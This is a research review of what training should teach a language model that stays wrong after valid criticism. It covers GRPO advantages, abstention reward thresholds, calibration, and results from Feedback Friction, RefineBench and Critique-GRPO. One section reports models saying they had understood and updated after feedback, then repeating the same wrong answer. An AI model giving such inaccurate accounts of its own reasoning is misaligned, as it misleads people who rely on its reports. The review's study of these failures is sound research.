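# What a model should learn from cases where it stays wrong after being criticized

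## The cases in question and the terms needed to discuss them

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It draws each token from probabilities that it computes using billions of stored numbers, called weights. Training the model means adjusting these weights. Developers first train it on a vast body of text, then on tasks: questions with known answers, programs that must pass tests, and exchanges in which the model answers, receives criticism and tries again. Many of these exchanges end with a right answer, but in some the second answer is also wrong even though the criticism was correct. The developer must then decide what, if anything, the model should learn from the record of that exchange.

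In an invented example, a model is asked to compute 47 × 86. It writes 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 272, and answers 4,032. A critic replies that the answer is wrong because 47 × 6 is not 272, and suggests working out 40 × 6 and 7 × 6 separately. The model does that and gets 282, but it drops a carry when adding 282 to 3,760 and answers 3,942. The correct product is 4,042, so the second answer is further off than the first.

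How should training update the weights in this case? The critic's advice was good and the model used it, but the second attempt failed at a different step from the one the critic had flagged. A third attempt might have succeeded or gone wrong somewhere else.

Current models multiply two-digit numbers correctly, but experiments with longer numbers show the same pattern. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models in a feedback loop on nine sets of questions, including five-digit multiplication. A solver model answers, and if it is wrong, a second model writes feedback. The second model has the correct answer, and a worked solution where one exists, but it is not supposed to give the answer away, and a filter masks the answer if the feedback includes it. The solver then tries again with the full history in view, for up to ten rounds.

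From here on, a "persistent error" is a case in which a model gives a wrong answer, receives valid criticism, and answers wrongly again. Criticism is valid if it correctly identifies the answer as wrong and any reasons it gives are correct. Telling the model only that its answer is wrong therefore counts as valid criticism, and it is the weakest of the three kinds of feedback that Jiang and colleagues tried. The second answer may repeat the first or differ from it. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 frontier models through repeated attempts with feedback and saw both patterns. Some models resubmitted the same attempt, while some revisions addressed every point in the feedback but failed because they broke a requirement that the earlier attempt had met.

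*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) sorts answers into those that stay correct, those that stay wrong, and those that switch in either direction. Most of its "stay-wrong" items stayed wrong after a polite request to answer again, which is not criticism. These items are similar to persistent errors, but evidence about them applies to persistent errors only with some care.

### Cases that look similar

A model corrects itself when it gives a wrong answer, receives criticism and then gives a right one. This is easy to tell apart from a persistent error if the scoring works. In one of Tran's tests, a follow-up message that did not contain the answer led Llama-3-8B to answer correctly on 24 of 160 questions it had apparently missed twice. A closer reading of the transcripts showed that it had answered 9 of those 24 correctly from the start, but the string-matching scorer had marked them wrong.

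A model may also be right to keep its answer when the criticism is bad. This behaviour is worth preserving and easy to lose, though it can look like stubbornness. In the 2026 paper *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, a chemistry model was told that its answers were wrong whether or not they were. It gave up between 22% and 32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones.

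The hardest case to separate is one where the model is right and the answer key is wrong. The example that Jiang and colleagues print to illustrate resistance to feedback may be such a case. A multiple-choice question asks which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, or Green Revolution. Llama-4-Scout picked wheat and cited the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. The feedback model, working from the key, replied that some other cereal came first, and Llama-4-Scout picked wheat again. But most histories begin the Green Revolution with Borlaug's programme in Mexico, which worked on wheat, so the model was probably right. A training pipeline cannot detect this kind of error because the critic and the grader rely on the same key.

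### How a case changes the weights

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate a target text. The developer pairs a prompt with the target, and training adjusts the weights so that each token of the target becomes more probable given the tokens before it. For 47 × 86, the target could be a correct working that ends in 4,042 or the words "I don't know". The procedure is the same for both, and someone has to choose and supply the target.

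Reinforcement learning with checkable, or "verifiable", rewards (RLVR) needs no target text. The model writes its own answers, and a program compares each one with the key and assigns a reward, usually 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the answers with higher rewards more probable. The reward covers the whole answer and, as Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) note in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, does not identify which step caused the failure. In the first attempt above, the correct 3,760 receives the same zero as the faulty 272.

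The most common method of this kind in the work on persistent errors and their neighbours is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. It samples a group of answers to one question and gives each answer an advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Every token of answer i receives the same A_i. Training makes those tokens more probable if A_i is positive and less probable if it is negative.

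*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models to abstain, uses groups of eight answers. If two answers in a group are right and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training strongly raises the probability of the two right answers and slightly lowers that of the six wrong ones.

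Now suppose none of the eight is right. Every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes every numerator 0. The standard deviation is 0 as well, so the formula read literally gives 0/0. Implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator, as in the version that *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, and the advantage is then exactly zero for all eight answers. This is an all-wrong group. Some versions of GRPO include a separate penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and that penalty can still move the weights, but the reward contributes nothing. (A group of eight right answers gives zero for the same reason.)

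A model can produce an all-wrong group on a question it sometimes solves. If each answer has an independent chance p of being right, a group of size G contains both right and wrong answers with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. At p = 0.05 and G = 8, this is about 34%, and nearly all the remaining groups are all wrong. So a model that solves a question one time in twenty learns nothing from about two out of three such groups. All-wrong groups are common with small models. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reports that, before any filtering of the questions, they made up 36% of groups for Qwen3-0.6B and 25% for Qwen3-1.7B.

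The answers in a GRPO group are normally first attempts, made without criticism, so an all-wrong group is not a persistent error. But the same arithmetic applies to revisions. If a pipeline samples eight revisions after one valid criticism and all eight fail, it gets eight zeros, so by default the model learns nothing from the case under plain GRPO. This default comes from the formula rather than from an argument that such cases have nothing to teach.

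### Confidence, coverage and the rule for abstaining

Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a confidence of 0.7, about 70% of them are correct. The usual summary measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers with similar confidence.

The Brier score judges a single answer. With q for the stated confidence and a equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the score is (q − a)², and lower is better. Had the model attached a confidence of 0.9 to its answer of 4,032, the score would be 0.81; at 0.2 it would be 0.04. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected score works out to

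(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The stated confidence affects only the first term, which is zero when q equals p. Honest reporting therefore gives the best expected score, and a score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) builds a training reward from the Brier score by subtracting it from the usual 1 or 0 for correctness.

Calibration doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence will separate its wrong answers from its right ones. A model that answers 40% of questions correctly and reports 0.4 confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to discard.

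Abstention means declining to answer. Two numbers describe a model that sometimes abstains: coverage, the share of questions it answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why both are needed. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives far fewer wrong answers but also far fewer right ones. That doesn't tell us which model is better at choosing what to leave out, because the second might do just as well if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest about. A fair comparison measures both models' risk at the same coverage.

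When should a model abstain? That depends on what each outcome earns. Write r_correct, r_wrong and r_abstain for the three rewards, and p for the chance that an answer would be right. Answering earns p · r_correct + (1 − p) · r_wrong on average, and abstaining earns r_abstain for certain. Answering is better when the first exceeds the second. Provided a right answer earns more than a wrong one, rearranging gives the general rule: answer only if

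p > (r_abstain − r_wrong) / (r_correct − r_wrong).

With rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, the threshold is (0 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5, the value Pan and colleagues derive for this scheme. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 1 for success, an adjustable c for falling back on a safe option and 0 for an error, so the threshold is c. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, so the threshold is λ/(1 + λ). Raising λ from 1 to 3 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75.

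Ordinary right-or-wrong marking gives abstaining the same zero as an error. The confidence threshold for answering is therefore 0, and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this marking causes much of the confident falsehood that persists after training.

The rule assumes p is known, but a persistent error is fairly weak evidence about p. A model with a 60% chance of answering correctly should answer under the +1, 0, −1 scheme, yet it would fail two independent attempts 16% of the time. The second attempt is not independent, because it follows a criticism that should help, so a second failure is probably stronger evidence than this calculation suggests. How much stronger depends on the question and the critic.

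A reward for abstaining also changes what happens when no answer in a group is right. In a group of eight, for example, seven answers might be wrong, with a reward of −1 each, and the eighth might be "I don't know", with a reward of 0. The mean is then −0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the abstention gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong answer gets about −0.38. Under right-or-wrong rewards the model would have learned nothing from this group, but now it is pushed strongly towards declining to answer.

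### Five views of the lesson

The literature contains five views of what a persistent error should teach:

- The model should learn the correct solution, so that training on the case makes a right working and a right answer more probable.
- The model should learn to be less confident, so that it may still give an answer of this kind but attaches a lower probability of being right to it.
- The model should learn to abstain, so that it says "I don't know" to this question and others like it.
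- The model should learn the limits of its abilities, so that it recognises tasks on which it tends to fail and changes course, for instance by undoing its changes or handing the work to another system.
- The model should learn nothing, so that the case leaves the weights as they were.

Hardly anyone argues for these positions with persistent errors in mind. Arora and colleagues come closest to stating one outright, since they want models "to reason about the limits of their capabilities", though their training involves no critic. Other positions have to be inferred from a method's design. For example, *Where Groups Split* (2026) describes a method that counts all-right and all-wrong groups as ineffective samples and gives them less weight. In practice, this amounts to the view that the model should learn nothing from these groups, though the method's designers might think differently about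 an error that persisted after good advice.

To settle the matter, researchers could collect one set of persistent errors, train copies of the same model on it with a different lesson for each copy, and compare the results. Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no study that does this. Jiang and colleagues have the right kind of cases and name fine-tuning as the most promising next step, but they did not try it because of the cost.

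Pan and colleagues study the most similar cases, though without any criticism. Some baselines for their method use questions that a model failed in all 256 sampled answers. One relabels these questions "I don't know", another drops them and trains only on correct answers, and a third trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to its wrong answers. Which treatment worked best depended on the model. Relabelling gave the best abstention scores on two datasets with Qwen3-8B but did worst with Llama-3.1-8B.

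Other comparisons are narrower. Zhang and colleagues compare training for accuracy with training for abstention on the same data, and Arora and colleagues compare their fallback training with the calibration reward of Damani and colleagues. Both studies use ordinary questions. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares deleting training examples, giving them more weight and rewriting their responses, but measures only the effect on abstention.

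## How often models stay wrong after valid criticism

How often a model stays wrong after valid criticism depends heavily on the model and on the criticism. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave models four rounds of specific criticism. Claude Opus 4.1 then still failed about 2% of the problems it had failed at first, while Llama-3.1-8B still failed about 71%. *Feedback Friction* is closer to the cases discussed here because its questions have definite answers and its critic is not allowed to reveal them.

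### Ten attempts with a well-informed critic

Jiang and colleagues tested three Llama models (Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-4-Scout and Llama-4-Maverick) and two settings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of which, Claude 3.7 Thinking, reasons at length before answering. A model left the ten-round loop as soon as it answered correctly, so accuracy could not fall from one round to the next.

The feedback had three levels. The least informative told the solver only that its answer was wrong. At the middle level, the solver saw the correct answer, plus the worked solution if there was one, and wrote a diagnosis of its mistake. It then tried again with the diagnosis but without the answer. At the most informative level, a separate model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the diagnosis from the same material. The masking filter hid the correct option's letter on multiple-choice questions. On five-digit multiplication, it also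 hid the partial products, because the solver could have just added them to get the answer.

The nine tasks covered competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), trivia (TriviaQA and PopQA), exam questions across many subjects (MMLU and MMLU Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA), and two kinds of multiplication. One was ordinary five-digit multiplication. In the other, the model had to treat the digits as base-16 numbers, which tests whether it can follow unfamiliar rules. For the trivia and exam questions, the critic had only the final answer to work from.

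Jiang and colleagues also estimated a ceiling for each model and task, the accuracy an ideal model would reach by using all the feedback it received. Faulty feedback lowers the ceiling, so a model's shortfall from it should reflect only failures to use good feedback. With the best feedback, accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the ceiling. Even the best models finished 15 to 25 percentage points short on AIME and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA. Those gaps are only about five to seven of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and roughly 6 to 16 of GPQA's 198 questions.

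The multiplication tasks gave the most extreme results. Both Claude models became nearly perfect at ordinary multiplication, but no model passed 20% on base-16 multiplication after ten rounds. The critic also had trouble with base-16 arithmetic, so some of those failures followed bad advice.

Llama-4-Maverick did better when it was given GPT-4.1 mini's diagnoses than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. Its accuracy was 26.7 points higher on AIME, at 73.3%, and 10.6 points higher on GPQA, at 96.5%.

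With the barest feedback, Maverick still left about 28 of the 198 GPQA questions unsolved after ten attempts. This is odd because each question has four options, so a solver that crossed off each rejected letter would be right by the fourth attempt without knowing any more science. Jiang and colleagues report that models often kept returning to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out.

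### What the unsolved questions contain

Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, read the two Claude models' exchanges and classify why questions stayed unsolved. It labelled a case "feedback resistance" if the solver failed to use clear and accurate feedback, and "feedback quality" if the feedback was wrong, vague or irrelevant. An "other" category covered ambiguous problems and right answers in the wrong format. Two people checked 50 errors per task and agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time.

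Resistance to good feedback accounted for 62.8% to 100% of the unsolved cases, depending on the task and the model. Poor feedback accounted for up to 30.8%, and the "other" category never exceeded 7.4%. Even though the critic had the correct answer, poor feedback accounted for at least a quarter of the unsolved cases on MMLU Pro and TriviaQA. A pipeline that counts every failed revision as resistance would mislabel these cases.

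Some of the highest percentages rest on very few cases. For Claude 3.7 Thinking on GPQA, the split was 85.7% resistance and 14.3% poor feedback, which would fit six cases and one case out of seven. The 100% figures for AIME can't rest on many more, because the whole test has 30 problems. The MMLU Pro figures are more reliable. The split for Claude 3.7 Thinking there (62.8%, 30.8% and 6.4%) fits 49, 24 and 5 cases out of 78.

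"Resistance" also covers any failure to use good feedback, though the name suggests only cases where the model won't change its answer. The model in the 47 × 86 example followed the critic's advice and then dropped a carry, and a sorter using these categories might well have labeled that resistance. The instructions to o4-mini included a label for problems beyond the model's knowledge, but the published results have no separate column for it.

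Wrong answer keys can also make a correct answer look like resistance, because o4-mini judged each case against the same key the critic used. The wheat question described earlier is probably one such case. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited six physics benchmarks and found flaws in the materials or the grading of all six. In many cases the model had solved the problem correctly and the reference solution was wrong. The share of resistance in *Feedback Friction* is therefore better read as an upper limit.

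### What predicts a persistent error

If persistent errors followed a simple pattern, a developer could predict them. Jiang and colleagues looked for one by examining the model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject, the length of the reasoning, and whether every model got the same questions wrong.

The results on confidence depend on the measure used. The first measure was the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its first answer. It predicted whether that answer was right but did not consistently predict whether feedback would help. The gains from feedback peaked at moderate confidence on GPQA and fluctuated on TriviaQA.

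The second measure, semantic entropy, looks at how much the model's answers vary. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to the same prompt, grouped them by final answer, and computed

H = −Σ P_i ln P_i,

where P_i is the estimated probability of answer i. If all 50 samples agree, H is 0. If the probability is split evenly between two answers, H is about 0.69. They then compared H with the improvement rate, (final accuracy − initial accuracy) / (1 − initial accuracy), which is the share of initially wrong answers that end up right. This rate was near zero when entropy was low and rose to between 0.4 and 0.8 when it was high. In other words, nearly all the errors persisted where the model kept giving one answer, against 20% to 60% where its answers varied.

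In the abstract for the conference proceedings, Jiang and colleagues conclude that confidence measured by semantic entropy predicts resistance. The measurements support this later conclusion, although another version of the paper still lists overconfidence among the causes it rules out. Part of the link comes from how confidence was measured, because the 50 samples came from a prompt that already contained the feedback. A model that gives the same wrong answer 50 times under those conditions is very likely to give it again in the next round.

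The model's familiarity with a subject showed no consistent effect on whether it stayed wrong. For PopQA, the researchers used monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a person or thing appeared in Llama-3.3's training data, and found no pattern. In a more direct test, they sampled 100 answers per question without feedback and grouped the questions by how often the model was right. The hardest MMLU Pro group contained 257 questions that Llama-3.3 got right at most 10% of the time. Feedback raised its accuracy on these from 8.6% to 69.6%, but they still made up about three-quarters of the roughly 100 questions it had wrong at the end.

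The evidence on how reasoning length affects resistance to criticism is limited to one model, Llama-4-Scout, on five-digit and six-digit multiplication. Scout initially got 2.2% of the five-digit problems and 0.9% of the six-digit problems right, and it improved more on the six-digit ones. This counts against the idea that models resist criticism more when a problem takes more steps, but two lengths of one task aren't enough to settle the question.

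The last null result is that different models got stuck on different questions. At least one of the three Llama models failed 163 MMLU Pro questions, but all three failed only 30 of these. On GPQA the figures were 29 and 2. Jiang and colleagues conclude that failures are often idiosyncratic, which is a fair description, but the overlap is much larger than chance would produce. The MMLU Pro sample had about 1,200 questions, and each model failed 88 of them on average. If the failures were independent, we would expect all three models to fail the same question less than once. Something about those 30 questions makes wrong answers hard to correct, and for some of them it could be an error in the answer key.

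Asking models whether they have accepted a correction is also a poor way to tell whether they will use it. After receiving feedback, models answered yes more than 95% of the time when asked whether they understood it, and more than 96% when asked about updating their belief. In one example, Llama-4-Scout had to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle lies closer to the centre than to any corner. It answered 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2. The feedback explained that the boundary of the region is made of slanted lines. Scout restated this correctly and said that its approach had changed, but then described the region as a square and answered 1/4 again.

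### Making the model try something else

Most of the models ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token. Higher temperatures make the output more varied, so Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature by 0.15 each round for Llama-4-Scout and Llama-4-Maverick, hoping the models would move away from their wrong answers. The answers became more varied but were seldom right, and accuracy barely changed.

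A second remedy worked better. At each round the model produced 25 answers, and the researchers threw out any it had already tried. They picked one of the remaining answers at random, or one of the original 25 if none remained. Accuracy rose on all four tasks tested but stayed below the ceiling on each.

Each GPQA question has only three wrong options, so a model that answered one incorrectly ten times must have repeated a wrong answer at least seven times. Under this procedure, a repeat happens only if none of the 25 samples contains an untried answer. Unless the answers were misread, then, all 25 samples gave already rejected answers at least seven times, even though an untried option remained.

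The three grades of feedback don't include fresh attempts with no feedback, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the criticism and how much from the extra tries. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) compared different kinds of feedback on failed programs with sampling new programs, using small code-writing models and holding the amount of generated text equal. No kind of feedback did better than blind resampling. According to the paper, this doesn't prove the two equivalent, and small models are often poor at using criticism. Still, a model that solves a question on its fifth criticized attempt might also have solved it on a fifth fresh attempt.

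### Revision with and without guidance

Lee and colleagues tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no requirements, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets all of them. In the unguided setting, the model may revise its answer four times without receiving criticism. In the guided setting, it is told each time which requirements it missed.

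The table gives pass rates in percent. The last two columns, calculated from these rates, show the share of initially failing answers that still failed, assuming that no initially passing answer later failed.

| Model | First answer | Unguided, four revisions | Guided, one revision | Guided, four revisions | Still failing after one | Still failing after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 15.9 | 30.1 | 85% | 71% |
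| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.4 | 10.7 | 70.6 | 93.3 | 32% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 64.8 | 79.0 | 49% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 76.4 | 94.7 | 33% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 81.7 | 98.4 | 23% | 2% |

The models changed almost nothing without guidance. When they received it, the stronger models fixed most of their wrong answers, but a single round often left a quarter to a half of the failures uncorrected. A pipeline that stops after one criticism will therefore collect many "persistent errors" that another round or two would have fixed.

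GPT-5 had one of the best first-answer scores but ended behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which started 19 points lower. Answering and revising are evidently different skills, although the tests capped output length and ran GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, which may have held it back.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears in both studies and looks far more correctable in the one by Lee and colleagues than in *Feedback Friction*. The main reason is probably that the criticism reveals more of the answer. Lee and colleagues wrote most of their checklists from the reference answers, so an unmet requirement can come close to stating what the right answer contains. *Feedback Friction* uses a masking filter to prevent this. Experts who reviewed 854 of the checklist items also judged about 4% of them inappropriate, enough to affect up to a third of the 100 problems they came from. A model that satisfies the whole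 checklist 98.4% of the time has therefore probably earned some of its score by complying with bad requests.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the full checklist, without being told which items it had missed, its pass rate after four revisions rose from 31.3% to 75.8%. In another test, the researchers revealed only half of the requirements, and models fixed the faults they had been told about but mostly missed the others. Correct criticism can therefore leave an answer wrong if it covers only some of the faults.

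In 2023, several self-correction methods, in which a model criticizes and revises its own work, showed encouraging results. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, Huang and colleagues (2023) then tested self-correction on reasoning problems and found that revision often brings no consistent improvement without good outside feedback. Tyen and colleagues (2023) put a related finding in their title: language models cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them. Finding errors remains difficult. In tests reported in *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026), even commercial models scored below 65% at telling correct solution attempts from incorrect ones. They did worse at locating the error and worse still at proposing a useful next step.

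### How much detail the criticism needs

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested newer models with criticism of varying detail. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult user requests and had a model plant an error in each, for example by swapping a name or reversing a condition in code. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised each answer once, using feedback that explained how to fix the error, pointed out the problem, or indicated only that something was wrong.

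| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash, errors fixed | Qwen3-8B, errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

More detail helped both models, and it helped the smaller one most. Even with instructions for the repair, Qwen3-8B left about one error in five unfixed, against about one in 23 for Gemini 3 Flash. (Elsewhere the paper gives somewhat lower figures for Qwen3-8B, 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with full instructions.)

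These rates probably understate how often models persist in their own errors, because neither model had made the mistake it was correcting and so had no earlier reasoning to repeat. Both models did worse on complaints taken from users' real chats, where Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the problems with feedback and 70% without it, and Qwen3-8B resolved 53% and 26%. But the judge model that produced these numbers agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real conversations, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the planted errors.

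Don-Yehiya and colleagues also took the planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash had fixed with feedback but not without it, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which of the two revisions was better. It chose the one that fixed the error only 54.6% of the time. A pipeline that used such a grader to judge revisions would discard many successful corrections, or even train the model towards the uncorrected answer.

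### Models of 2026

The percentages in *Feedback Friction* describe models from early 2025 and shouldn't be applied to current ones. The general pattern has held up better. Detailed criticism still works better than a bare "wrong", small models still leave more errors unfixed, and some errors survive even in stronger models. Yen and colleagues saw frontier models in 2026 resubmit failed attempts unchanged, just as Maverick returned to options already identified as wrong.

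As models have improved, faulty benchmark items have come to make up a larger share of the answers marked wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* reports that once experts had corrected the faulty items, GPT-5.6-Sol solved more than 90% of the problems on every benchmark within four attempts. Suppose that 30 questions in a set of 1,000 have wrong keys and that the model gives the true answer to all 30. Those questions account for a tenth of the answers marked wrong if there are 300 in total, but half if there are only 60.

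Formatting can also distort the count. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) examined whether models that seem to correct themselves have really changed their answers. One large model, Hy3, appeared to gain 27.5 percentage points on MMLU when it revised its work. But the scoring program could not read its first answer in about half of the cases, perhaps often because the model had run out of space before stating a result. Where the program could read both answers, the revision never changed the answer. The entire apparent gain could therefore have come from repaired formatting, though the evidence is exploratory and covers few questions.

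## The view that the model should learn the correct solution

On this view, training should teach the model to solve the questions it keeps getting wrong. A model has little left to learn from questions it always gets right, and ordinary reinforcement learning already works on those it sometimes gets right. A correct solution would add the most on questions the model fails even with help. Maniparambil and colleagues make a similar argument about all-wrong groups, which they place at the frontier of the model's competence. They say that score-based training tends to sharpen what a model can already do instead of extending it, because these groups yield no signal.

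Criticism also carries more information than a score. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who studied abstention) treats finding a correct solution as a search problem. Suppose the solution has L steps and the model has S choices at each. A score of zero rules out only one of the S^L possible sequences. If a critic points to the first wrong step, the model can settle the steps one at a time, which takes about L × S attempts at most. With ten steps and five choices at each, that is about 50 attempts at most, compared with nearly ten million possible sequences.

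The calculation assumes that the critic always finds the first wrong step and that the model then repairs it without breaking anything else. In the 47 × 86 example, the critic found the first wrong step, but the model repaired one step and dropped a carry at another.

Most support for this view has to be inferred from training methods, but Zhang and colleagues come close to stating it. They say one defect of training on scores alone is "persistent failures", which are questions that a trained model keeps getting wrong without criticism. They designed a method called Critique-GRPO to remove these failures.

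### Critique-GRPO

The method adds criticism to GRPO in three steps. First, the model writes several answers to a question. A checking program or another model gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0 and a criticism. The criticism may be a statement that the solution is incorrect, that statement plus the right answer, or a step-by-step critique, which GPT-4o wrote in the main experiments.

Next, the model revises the answers, but only if none of them is right. It revises using the question, its own answer and the criticism. The pipeline then scores the revisions and keeps a few, taking correct ones first.

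Finally, the kept revisions join the first answers in one group, and each member's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Unlike the GRPO formula given earlier, this version does not divide by the standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues got the best results with seven first answers for each revision. If all seven are wrong and the revision is right, the average reward is 0.125, so the revision gets +0.875 and each first answer gets −0.125.

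Training then makes the revision more probable as a reply to the question, without the failed answer or the criticism in the prompt. The aim is for the model to answer correctly the first time. A successful revision may contain steps that the model would rarely take on its own, so the method gives extra weight to improbable tokens. It replaces a token's probability p with p/(p + 0.1), which raises 0.05 to 0.33 but leaves 0.9 unchanged.

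Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 41.18% on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge after plain GRPO, and 47.08% after Critique-GRPO with step-by-step critiques. Of that gain, 1.5 points came from dropping the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, a change that does not involve criticism. Adding revisions made in response to critiques and selecting the good ones contributed 1.3 points. Extra weight on improbable tokens, applied only to those revisions, contributed 3.1.

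Another experiment gives a better idea of how useful the leftover failures are. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with GRPO until it stopped improving, then had it revise its remaining failures using step-by-step critiques. Fine-tuning the model on the successful revisions raised its average from 41.18% to 43.15%.

The method has also made some models worse. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that Critique-GRPO lowered Qwen3-1.7B's average score on six mathematics tests from 34.07% to 31.85%, while plain GRPO raised it to 45.38%. Qwen3-0.6B also got worse with Critique-GRPO. Both models were smaller than any that Zhang and colleagues trained, and the critic was a 4-billion-parameter model instead of GPT-4o. Weak criticism or weak revising could explain the result, but the comparison doesn't separate the two. Zhang and colleagues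 did find that bad criticism does harm. When they swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques, training became unstable and performance fell.

### Which failures a criticism can rescue

Before building the method, Zhang and colleagues tested whether criticism could help where scores had stopped helping. They trained three models with plain GRPO on 4,000 mathematics questions. For each model, they took the best version and collected the training questions it still got wrong in all four attempts. They then had the model revise each wrong answer with each kind of criticism.

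The table's first column of figures gives the failed questions as a percentage of the training set. The other columns give the percentage of those questions that criticism rescued, meaning that at least one revision was right.

| Model | Failed all four attempts | Rescued by "incorrect" | Rescued by "incorrect" and the right answer | Rescued by a step-by-step critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 29.07 | 7.05 | 6.88 | 55.37 |
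| Qwen3-8B-Base | 17.18 | 11.21 | 12.23 | 66.96 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.75 | 8.67 | 10.67 | 20.00 |

Feedback consisting only of the word "incorrect" is a rough control for the effect of extra attempts, since it gives the model no information beyond what the experiment's design already implies. With this feedback and four more attempts, Qwen2.5-7B-Base solved about 7% of the problems it had failed. With the step-by-step critique, it solved nearly eight times as many, so the critique's content must have made most of the difference.

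When the criticism gave the right answer, the checker accepted only 1.98% of Qwen2.5-7B-Base's revisions. This is odd because the checker tests only the final answer, which the model could have copied from the criticism. Either the model reworked the problem and kept its own result, or the checker could not parse its output. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an answer without an explanation gives the model little guidance.

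The step-by-step critiques revealed much more than where a mistake was. The example Zhang and colleagues print goes through the student's work in seven steps, outlines the correct approach and then states the final answer. The 55% therefore measures the effect of a partial solution by a stronger model. It isn't comparable with the results of *Feedback Friction*, where a filter hid the answer.

About 40% of the critiques for Qwen2.5-7B-Base were also invalid. Zhang and colleagues call a critique valid if it is well formed and usable, so a valid critique can still give wrong reasons. But invalid critiques explain few of the failed questions, because the model received critiques of four wrong answers per question, and 95.10% of the questions got at least one valid critique. That leaves about 40% of the failed questions, or roughly 460 out of 1,160, on which the model received a valid critique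 and every revision was still wrong. Unless the critiques were mistaken, these are persistent errors.

Qwen3-8B, the strongest of the three models, had the fewest failures, but criticism helped it correct the smallest share of them. It failed 150 questions, then solved 30 of them after a step-by-step critique and 13 after being told only "incorrect". As models improve, one round of criticism may fix a smaller share of their remaining failures, though 150 questions and one model are thin evidence for a trend.

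### When every revision fails

For the 460 questions, Critique-GRPO adds the failed revision to seven failed first answers, so the enlarged group is also all wrong and every advantage is again 0. A failed revision can get a negative advantage only if the pipeline also keeps a successful revision for the same question. With Critique-GRPO, the model therefore learns from a question whose first answers all failed only if criticism leads to a correct revision.

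Changing the average doesn't solve this. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, train a model to produce its revised answers without seeing the feedback. They compare each revision with the average reward of the first answers:

A_i = R(revision i) − average R(first answers).

This has an advantage over comparing revisions with each other. If all the first answers fail and all the revisions succeed, each revision gets +1, whereas that comparison would give each one zero. But if the first answers and the revisions all fail, the formula also gives zero (0 − 0).

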